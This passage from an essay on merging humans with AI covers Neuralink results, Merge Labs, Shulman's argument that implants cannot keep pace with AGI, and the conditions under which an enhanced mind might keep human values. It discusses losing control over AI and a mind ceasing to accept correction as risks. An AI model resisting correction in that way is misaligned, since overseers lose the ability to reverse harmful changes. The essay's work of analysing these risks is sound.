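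Neuralink measures how fast its patients can select targets on a screen. Arbaugh, a patient who can't move his hands, reached 8 bits per second, while the company's engineers manage about 10 with an ordinary mouse. That is a wonderful result for him, but it restores an ability most people already have.

Altman has a company in this field too, Merge Labs, which shares its name with the idea in his 2017 essay. In January 2026 it announced about $250 million in funding from OpenAI and other investors. It hopes to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound, without pushing electrodes into brain tissue. This approach could eventually reach far more of the brain, but it was still a research plan at the time of the announcement.

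AI has advanced much faster than brain implants. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, taking up to three days on some of them. A year later, the company's newer system solved five of the six within the four and a half hours students get. Over roughly the same period, Neuralink went from one patient to twelve.

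*We have to Upgrade*, which supports merging, estimated in March 2023 that people would need about 15 years to upgrade their minds but had only about 6 years of control over AI left. Some readers thought even 15 years was far too optimistic. One, who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI safety, had come to think that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. In early 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave mind uploading about a 1 percent chance of arriving before AGI.

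Shulman (2023) goes further in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, arguing that even a successful implant would not help for long. AI research would keep improving the machine half of a hybrid while the human half stayed much the same. The available enhancements would let people keep up with AGI for no more than "a few weeks or months", rather than the couple of decades Kurzweil had allowed, and after that a human-AI cyborg would basically be an AI system.

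Shulman is writing about ability, and the brain might still supply the hybrid's goals. But getting the software to understand and accept those goals is the alignment problem again, now with the software connected to somebody's brain. Shulman thinks it would be strange to give an advanced AI read-write access to human brains if you don't trust it. If you do trust it, you can simply talk to it, since it will be very good at understanding what you mean. He sees the speed of human thought as the real bottleneck, which a faster connection would not change.

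He expects large gains in intelligence to be difficult in adults anyway, because much of the difference between people's abilities arises while the brain is developing. He thinks implants would be more useful for checking whether people are honest. If American and Chinese leaders could each verify that the other was telling the truth about a treaty on AGI, the treaty would be more likely to succeed. Such an implant might help secure the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, even though it wouldn't make anyone superintelligent.

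Shulman is more hopeful about emulation, since people could speed up emulated minds, copy them and gradually enhance them into superintelligences that began as humans. However, like Yudkowsky, he thinks that what researchers learn about the brain while working toward emulation could lead to an AGI first. That AGI could learn the way humans do but share none of their desires.

AI might also speed up emulation. Sandberg, who has long supported it, said in the January conversation that falling computing costs would make it more feasible, and Shulman thinks an advanced AGI could develop the technology quickly. In that case, people would already be relying on an AGI powerful enough to do great harm, and somebody would have had to make it trustworthy without help from uploads.

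### The conditions for keeping values

A merging mind would have a fair chance of keeping human values if it began as a decent person's own brain or as an accurate copy of that person, including their motives. It would have to understand its values well enough to predict what a change would do to them. It would make changes one at a time and try them on copies first, and people who had not changed would compare each result with the original. Those people would need the power to reverse a change even if the altered mind liked it. Any added machinery would have to learn its goals from the human part and keep accepting correction after it became smarter than that part. Several different people would have to advance together, so that each still needed the others' consent.

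People merging with AI would also have to be free to go slowly. A group that tests every change for a year will fall behind one that doesn't, and behind any AI that keeps improving. Selection among uploads would also favour those who skipped the tests. The careful group could keep its values but have little influence over the future unless the law, or an agreement between governments, slowed the others down.
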